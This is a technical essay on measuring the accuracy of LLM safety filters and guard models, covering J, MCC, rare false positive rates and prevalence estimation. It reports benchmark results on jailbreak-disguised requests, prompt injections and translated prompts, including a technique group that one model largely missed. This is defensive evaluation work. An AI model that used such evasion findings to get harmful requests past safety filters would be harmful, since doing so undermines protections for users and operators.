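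The BELLS score gives a quarter of the weight to each of these detection rates and half to one minus the FPR. This is balanced accuracy with plain and disguised requests counted equally, so J is twice the score minus one. LLM Guard's score of 0.70 corresponds to a J of 0.40, the average of 0.80 on disguised requests and zero on plain ones. If only one harmful request in ten were disguised, LLM Guard's J would be 0.08.

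Even 0.80 overstates performance, because none of the harmless prompts in the score were disguised. A filter could do well by recognising the disguise and ignoring the request inside it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the study, reports that specialised filters flagged even a question about how to make hot chocolate when it was placed in a jailbreak template.

The successor benchmark fixes this by disguising harmless requests too. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems, both specialised filters and general-purpose language models. They rewrote 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests using nine groups of techniques, and counted a harmless request as harmless whatever its disguise. The table shows six systems tested on both kinds of prompt.

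| System | Plain: TPR | Plain: FPR | Plain: J | Disguised: TPR | Disguised: FPR | Disguised: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.93 | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Lakera Guard | 0.90 | 0.203 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
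| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

J fell for all six, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest J on plain prompts and the third highest on disguised ones. Ministral 3B dropped from second to fifth. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught almost as many disguised requests as plain ones. Most of its decline came from false alarms, which rose from a fifth of harmless prompts to more than half, so a test made up only of harmful prompts would have shown little of the decline. The disguised prompts derive from only part of the plain set, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but differences this large are unlikely to come from that alone.

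Error rates can differ just as much between two test sets for nominally the same task. Waibl and colleagues tested models on two public collections of prompt injections, which are text meant to slip new instructions to a model. GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% of the injections in one collection and 36.5% in the other, with FPRs of 1.2% and 3.5%, so its J was 0.95 on the first and 0.33 on the second. The researchers had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not for injected instructions, and this may have mattered more in one collection than in the other.

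### New prompts, languages and harmless inputs

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

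These figures are accuracies, so a change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts could explain part of the fall, but it cannot be the main reason. Harmful prompts made up 93% of the new set, a much higher share than in the public set. According to Young's counts, Qwen3Guard caught at least 84% of the harmful public prompts, even if all its errors there were misses. It caught at most 36% of the harmful new prompts, even if it wrongly flagged every harmless one.

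Young suspects that the public prompts, or others like them, were in the guards' training data. But many of the new prompts also present harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may be harder. The study cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters little to somebody who has to rely on the published 91.0%. Young proposes making generalisation the primary measure of a guard. The gap between results on public and new prompts is not enough by itself, because a guard that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no gap.

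A classifier's measured detection rate can also depend on who wrote the test prompts. In an early run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of harmful prompts, which made Waibl and colleagues suspicious because a related Mistral model had written some of them. After another model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral 3B's detection rate fell to 94%. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, so its detection rate on those must have fallen by roughly nine points. No other system's score changed materially.

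Changing the language of requests affects some systems far more than others. When Waibl and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, GPT-5.2 still caught 89% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, almost the same as on plain prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 41% of the harmful ones, down from 65% on plain prompts, and Ministral 3B flagged 20% of the harmless ones, up from 1.7%. Readers therefore cannot correct benchmark results for unfamiliar languages by a fixed amount.

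*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similar differences in how often guards flag harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The study's own guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. ShieldGemma's result is less impressive because a small version of it caught just 18% of plain harmful requests in BELLS-O.

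### Judging a detector by its worst case

The changes described so far could be unintentional, but attackers also cause deliberate ones by looking for inputs that a detector misses and sending more of them. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore propose comparing detectors by their expected cost when an attacker adapts to them within limits that the evaluator sets in advance.

Their attacker can influence three things: how often attacks occur, how many go undetected, and how many harmless-looking events set off an alarm. If a share e of attacks can evade the detector completely, and a share a of harmless events can be made to trigger it, then

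worst-case TPR = TPR × (1 − e)

worst-case FPR = a + FPR × (1 − a).

With e at one third and a at 0.01, Filter A's rates become 0.60 and 0.02, as in the example at the start of this section. The evaluator also sets a range for prevalence and picks the threshold that minimizes the operator's highest cost within that range. A claimed maximum cost for a detector is "robust" if no attacker within these limits can push the cost above it.

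The best defence against such an attacker may have a lower J. In one of their examples, devices in a wireless network check whether their neighbours forward messages correctly, with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.50. Both kinds of error are equally bad. If the operator believes every report, the operator will be wrong up to 50% of the time, depending on how often neighbours misbehave. If the operator ignores one report in five at random, TPR falls to 0.60 and FPR to 0.40, so the operator will be wrong 40% of the time however the neighbours behave. This lowers J from 0.25 to 0.20 but improves the worst case.

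Cárdenas and colleagues also applied the method to their buffer overflow detector. They assumed that 10% of attacks would evade it and that one harmless program start in 10,000 would set off an extra alarm. Under these assumptions, the best threshold was stricter than the original. In the first period, it had caught 10 of the 13 attacks with no false alarms, while the original had caught all 13 with about 23 false alarms. In the weeks of operation, the stricter threshold had an expected cost of 0.027, compared with 0.069 for the original and 0.060 for flagging nothing.

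This success was partly luck. The published figures imply that the worst-case costs of the two thresholds differ by only about 0.1%, and if the researchers had assumed that 9% of attacks would evade the detector, the method would have led them to keep the original threshold. Selecting by MCC would also have led to the stricter threshold (0.88 against 0.60) without any reasoning about attackers, while selecting by J would have led to the original (1.00 against 0.77). MCC's emphasis on avoiding false alarms happened to suit a period when false alarms were part of the problem.

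J, MCC, F1 and expected cost are usually calculated from a TPR averaged over the attacks in the test set. An attacker who knows which type the detector misses can send only that type, so the relevant figure is the lowest TPR among the types available. GPT-5.2 caught 84% of the disguised requests in BELLS-O. It caught at least 88% in eight of the nine groups of techniques but only 12% in the ninth, so the average is of little use against an attacker who has found the ninth.

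Reporting worst cases also has problems. Somebody has to choose limits on what the attacker can do, and Cárdenas and colleagues accept that estimating them is not easy. Without limits, an attacker could eventually find something that any detector misses, so every detector would have a worst-case TPR near zero. An operator who prepares for an attacker who never comes may also accept worse performance than necessary. And an input that evades a filter does harm only if it then works on the model behind it, which Waibl and colleagues did not test. The average still fairly describes misuse by people who don't try to hide it, provided the test set resembles what they send.

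### What rates by type of input can recover

A defender of average measures can reply that developers can easily restore much of this information by reporting TPR and FPR for each type of input. Readers can then apply their own weights and calculate the averages for their own service. Results for two systems on plain requests in BELLS-O show how much this can matter.

| | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's omni-moderation |
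|---|---|---|
| TPR, all 11 types of harm weighted equally | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| TPR, scams and other manipulation | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| TPR, self-harm | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| FPR | 0.003 | 0.023 |

GPT-5.2 looks clearly better on average, but its large advantage would disappear at a support service where 80% of the harmful requests concerned self-harm and 20% concerned manipulation. GPT-5.2 would catch 72% of those requests and omni-moderation 77%. J would also be higher for omni-moderation, at 0.75 compared with 0.72. That lead is small, though, and each type has only 100 prompts.

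Separate rates for harmless inputs are just as informative. GPT-5.2's FPR on disguised prompts was 8% overall, but it flagged 48% of harmless prompts in one of the nine groups, 19% in another and at most 1% in each of the other seven. In the group where GPT-5.2 missed nearly all harmful requests, the specialised detectors PIGuard and LLM Guard caught 90% and 100% of them. But they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless prompts in that group, giving J values of 0.02 and 0, so they were detecting the disguise rather than the harm. Calculating J separately for each type of input reveals this, whereas an overall TPR would count their detections as successes.

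Reweighting works only for types that the test includes, and only if the rates within each type are stable. The new harmful inputs in the Filter A example would have had no row in the original report. To get some idea of this risk, a developer can keep whole types of attack out of training and threshold selection, much as Bouke and colleagues did for intrusion detection, and report the results on them separately. This shows how far detection can fall on new types of attack, but the next new type may be easier or harder to detect than those held out.

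## How well rare rates and deployment prevalence can be estimated

Even when deployment inputs resemble the test set, developers must estimate a classifier's error rates from a limited number of labelled cases. Very low values of FPR and prevalence are hard to estimate because samples contain few false alarms and few harmful messages. Small errors in estimating a low FPR hardly affect J, but they can greatly change the estimates of precision, MCC and expected cost at deployment. Those three estimates also require an estimate of prevalence.

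### How many harmless cases a low false positive rate requires

If a filter's true FPR is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A test with no false alarms is therefore good evidence that the FPR is below 3/n, but not that it is zero. To support an FPR of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Supporting Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

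This test is also hard to pass. A filter with a true FPR of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the rate the developer wants to support, would still have about a one in four chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30,000 cases. The developer would then need a larger test.

Public benchmarks are far too small to estimate very low FPRs. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a guard that flagged none of them could still have an FPR as high as 1.2%. The three datasets in the Artificial Analysis comparison have about 5,900 harmless prompts in total, and a guard that flagged none of those could still have an FPR of 0.05%. At that rate, if one message in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in six of the guard's flags might be right.

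Developers sometimes report very low rates without giving the number of cases tested. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that two of its Claude models refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, and that two others refused 0%. If 0.075% represents a single refusal, there were about 1,300 requests, and the models with no refusals could have a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The results would then be no reason to think the models differ.

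Reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR has the same difficulty. With 1,000 harmless cases, an FPR of 0.001 allows one false alarm, so the one or two highest-scoring harmless cases determine the threshold. A different sample could substantially change the threshold and the reported TPR.

### What one false alarm in 20,000 leaves open

In the infiltration test by Thiyagarajan and Williams, the DecisionTable classifier caught all 36 attacks and raised one false alarm on 20,000 harmless flows. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, can turn that false alarm count into a 95% interval for the true FPR. It excludes any rate that would produce a count at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. The resulting interval runs from about 1 to 280 false alarms per million harmless flows.

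The table applies that range at a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, with TPR held at 1.

| | Lowest FPR in the interval | Observed FPR | Highest FPR in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR per 100,000 flows | 0.13 | 5 | 28 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| MCC | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| J | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The share of DecisionTable's alarms that are real could be anywhere from fewer than one in ten to nearly all. J looks precise only because the table holds TPR fixed. By the same method, catching 36 of 36 attacks gives a lower bound on TPR of about 0.90, so J could also be as low as about 0.90. On Heartbleed, BayesNet caught all 11 attacks and had a measured J above 0.999, but the lower bound on its TPR is only about 0.72.

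The counts also weaken an argument for MCC. MCC separated DecisionTable from OneR, and J did not, but the difference was only one false alarm against five. If each of the six false alarms had been equally likely to come from either classifier, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the difference MCC responded to may be due to chance.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the flows are independent. The 36 infiltration flows came from a single afternoon of simulated attacks, so they provide less evidence about new attacks than 36 separate intrusions would.

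### Uncertainty in the summary measures

In *Never Mind the Metrics*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) responded to papers recommending MCC by studying how much such measures vary by chance. One of their examples has 20 positives and 40 negatives, with 80% of each classified correctly. J is 0.60, but its standard error is about 0.11, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Lovell and colleagues found wide distributions for MCC, balanced accuracy and F1, and concluded that this uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. A developer needs about four times as many cases to halve the uncertainty.

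They also argue that the number of rare cases in a test set matters more than their share of it. Adding or removing harmless cases changes the set's balance, but doesn't make the estimate of TPR any better or worse.

Whether a test needs more harmful or more harmless cases depends on whether it is meant to estimate J or precision. If a developer tests Filter A (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.01) on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless cases, the standard error is 0.03 for TPR and 0.001 for FPR, so almost all the uncertainty in J comes from the 100 harmful cases. For a stricter classifier such as Filter B (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.0001), most of the uncertainty in precision at a low prevalence comes from the harmless cases, because B would raise only about one false alarm across all 10,000 of them.

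Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) say in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* that researchers often compare MCCs without any measure of uncertainty. The paper describes two ways to calculate a confidence interval for a single MCC. The simpler method estimates how chance variation in the four cell counts affects MCC, then sets the same margin above and below the estimated MCC. But the distribution of MCC is often lopsided, especially near 1. The second method therefore converts MCC with Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. It then calculates the interval on the new scale and converts it back.

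For DecisionTable's MCC of 0.986, the simple method gives an interval from 0.96 to 1.01, although MCC cannot exceed 1. Fisher's transformation gives 0.91 to 0.998. Both intervals are still too optimistic because they assume that DecisionTable, which missed no attacks in the test, would never miss one. They also apply only at the test set's prevalence. At a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, uncertainty about FPR alone gives a much wider range, 0.26 to 0.97, as shown in the table above.

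Itaya and colleagues also give methods for calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two MCCs measured on the same cases. Separate intervals for each MCC are not enough, because classifiers tested on the same cases tend to misclassify the same ones.

### Working back from the flag rate to prevalence

Developers can count how many messages a classifier flags in real traffic without labelling any of them. In principle, they can use the flag rate to estimate prevalence. As with judges and with refusals on real traffic, the flag rate β is on average FPR + J × φ. Solving for prevalence gives

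φ = (β − FPR) / J.

This correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Researchers now apply it to language models used as judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's denominator is Youden's index (J), and that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

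A high J doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, however. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, Filter A flags 1.0089% of messages, and the formula correctly returns (0.010089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.0001. But if the developer's estimate of the FPR is off by 0.001, the estimated prevalence shifts by about 0.0011, eleven times the true value. If the developer believes the FPR is 0.009, the estimate is about 0.0012, and if they believe it is 0.011, the estimate is negative.

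When harm is rare, the size of the FPR relative to prevalence matters more for estimating prevalence than J does. Filter B is therefore much better for this than Filter A, although its J is only 0.60. A 10% relative error in Filter A's FPR shifts the estimate by 0.0011, while the same relative error in Filter B's FPR shifts it by less than 0.00002.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimate HIV prevalence among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found a TPR of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

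Their formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance ≈ [ β(1 − β) / n + φ² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m + (1 − φ)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / r ] / J².

Here n is the number of cases behind the flag rate, and m and r are the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless cases. When harm is rare, φ² makes the middle term tiny, so labelling more harmful cases hardly helps. Only labelling more harmless cases shrinks the last term. For Filter A at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about five million labelled harmless cases to reduce the standard error to half the true prevalence. Labelling 40,000 random messages from real traffic and counting the harmful ones would give the same precision.

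Some versions of the correction hide this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers are similar, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate is below the judge's FPR of 3.2%, which was estimated from 94 labelled pairs. A prevalence can't be negative, but a negative estimate is a useful sign that the flag rate and the assumed error rates are inconsistent. Readers could mistake a zero for evidence that there are no similar pairs.

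When a judge flags nothing, the correction has no flags to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check transaction agents, describes such a batch and argues that bounding the true rate then requires human labels. Those labels need not cover the whole batch. If a developer has a reliable TPR for the same kind of traffic, zero flags in n cases means prevalence is probably below 3 / (n × TPR).

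Because J doesn't depend on prevalence, the correction can stay accurate when the share of positives differs between the labelled set and the test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the correction with a method that converts each judge score into the average human label for that score. The score-based method gave intervals nine times narrower, but when the shares differed, its estimates were off by as much as 0.14, while the correction's average error stayed below 0.007. The test used pairs of answers in which each outcome was about equally common, so it doesn't show that the correction works for rare harms.

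### Sampling by score and reweighting

Developers can get better estimates by using the classifier to choose which cases to label, rather than to supply the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest had run daily for over a year.

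1. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score.
2. The system samples items with known probabilities, which are higher for items with more views and higher scores. A small constant in the formula gives low-scoring items a chance too.
3. A language model labels the sampled items according to the written policy, and people check a random part of its work.
4. The system weights each item by the inverse of its sampling probability. An item that was 100 times as likely to enter the sample counts for one hundredth as much.

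The weighting removes the bias towards risky items. If the safety model becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes noisier but not systematically wrong. In three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each area, Dobi and colleagues could detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%.

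Suppose a million messages include 100 harmful ones. Filter A flags 10,089 messages, of which 90 are harmful, and leaves ten harmful ones among the other 989,911. The developer can label at most 10,000 messages.

| | 10,000 at random | 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages found, on average | 1 | 45 |
| Standard error of the estimate, per million messages | 100 | 46 |

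Random sampling would need about 47,000 labels to match the second design, but this improvement is much smaller than the 45-fold increase in harmful messages found, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the messages that Filter A did not flag. The developer will usually find no harmful messages among the 5,000 unflagged ones sampled, a result compatible with nearly 600 in the whole unflagged group. Dividing messages more finely by score helps if missed harmful messages tend to score just below the threshold, but it helps less if attackers have found inputs that the classifier scores as completely safe. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines score bands with unequal sampling probabilities and proves that, under mild conditions, this gives a smaller average error than either technique alone.

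The labels also need to be very accurate. If the labeller has a TPR of 0.90 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless items, a true prevalence of 1 in 10,000 will look like about 11 in 10,000. Reweighting cannot fix this. In another version of the paper, Dobi and colleagues show that the relative error from false positives is roughly the labeller's FPR divided by prevalence, so they use most of their checking budget on negatives. They report that the language model's accuracy and F1 were close to those of human reviewers, but similar scores on a test set do not establish that its FPR is low enough to estimate the prevalence of a rare policy violation.

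### Published figures for chatbots

Dobi and colleagues keep Pinterest's actual prevalence confidential, but some AI developers have published estimates for chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of distress or dependence.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
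| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures are not fully comparable, since the one for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change numbers this low and that it has to accept some false positives, but it gives no error rates for its detection. A detector with an FPR of 0.01% would flag about 0.01% of messages even if none showed signs of psychosis or mania.

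*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The paper reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

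With so many conversations, chance variation is small. The estimate for conversations in which users appeared to have acted on false beliefs is 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. But that interval doesn't account for mistakes by the models doing the rating. The first filter kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's. These figures don't measure how often the model rated a moderate case as severe, and such errors could greatly affect the estimate for a category this rare.

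Neither set of figures measures attempts to misuse a chatbot, and the Claude.ai study deliberately excluded users with malicious intent. Flag rates give a rough upper limit on the prevalence of misuse. Correctly flagged messages are a subset of all flagged messages, so the prevalence φ cannot exceed the flag rate β divided by the TPR. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of production queries. If they caught at least half of the harmful queries on the topics they cover, at most 0.1% of all queries were harmful ones on those topics.

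These figures may not apply to other services. On Claude.ai, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A companionship app would probably have a much higher prevalence than a coding assistant. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

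### Messages, conversations and users

Prevalence also depends on what the developer counts. In OpenAI's figures, possible psychosis or mania is seven times as common among weekly users as among messages, because one message can be enough to count a user. Dobi and colleagues likewise distinguish the share of views that go to violating content from the share of users who see any of it.

The error rates must use the same unit as prevalence. Suppose Filter A checks every message, and each user sends 50 messages a week. If 0.01% of messages are harmful, about 0.9% of the filter's flags are correct. Prevalence is higher among users, at 0.07%, but if false alarms are independent, about 39% of harmless users will be flagged at least once in a week. Even if the filter catches every harmful user, only about 0.2% of the users it flags will be harmful. Combining the prevalence for users with the FPR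 for messages would give a precision of about 6%, roughly 30 times too high.

*Catching One in Five* acknowledges a mismatch of this kind. Its correction suggests that when a judge reports defects in 10% of turns, the true rate is 29% to 56%, but the TPR it uses is the share of failure patterns the judge found, not the share of defective turns. The paper therefore offers the range only as a rough illustration.

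For some harms, single messages are the wrong unit to measure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become clear only over several messages or separate conversations. A harmless-looking request may need a different label once a reviewer has read what came before, so a test of isolated messages cannot measure how well a classifier detects such cases.

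### Precision over a range of prevalences

A developer who doesn't know the prevalence can still calculate precision for every plausible value and account for the uncertainty in the FPR. Suppose testers ran both filters on 10,000 harmless cases, and Filter A raised 100 false alarms while Filter B raised one. The table uses 95% intervals for the FPR and holds the TPR at 0.90 for Filter A and 0.60 for Filter B.

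| Prevalence | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Filter A | 0.43–0.53 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.007–0.011 | 0.0007–0.0011 |
| Precision, Filter B | 0.92–1.00 | 0.52–1.00 | 0.10–0.96 | 0.01–0.70 |

For Filter A, prevalence is the main unknown. If at most one message in 1,000 is harmful, at least nine in ten of Filter A's flags will be wrong. For Filter B at low prevalences, uncertainty about the FPR matters at least as much. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, Filter B's flags could be almost all correct or nine-tenths wrong, and a better estimate of prevalence would not settle which.

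Unlabeled real traffic can narrow that range. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so the flag rate sets an upper limit on the FPR. At a prevalence of 0.01%, Filter B would flag about 0.016% of messages, so its FPR could be no higher than about 0.016%, compared with the upper limit of 0.056% from the test.

Once a classifier is in use, reviewers can easily measure its precision directly, without knowing the prevalence or either error rate. If they label 200 randomly chosen flags and find that 38 are right, precision is 19%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 25%. To estimate how much harm the classifier misses, though, they still have to label messages it did not flag.
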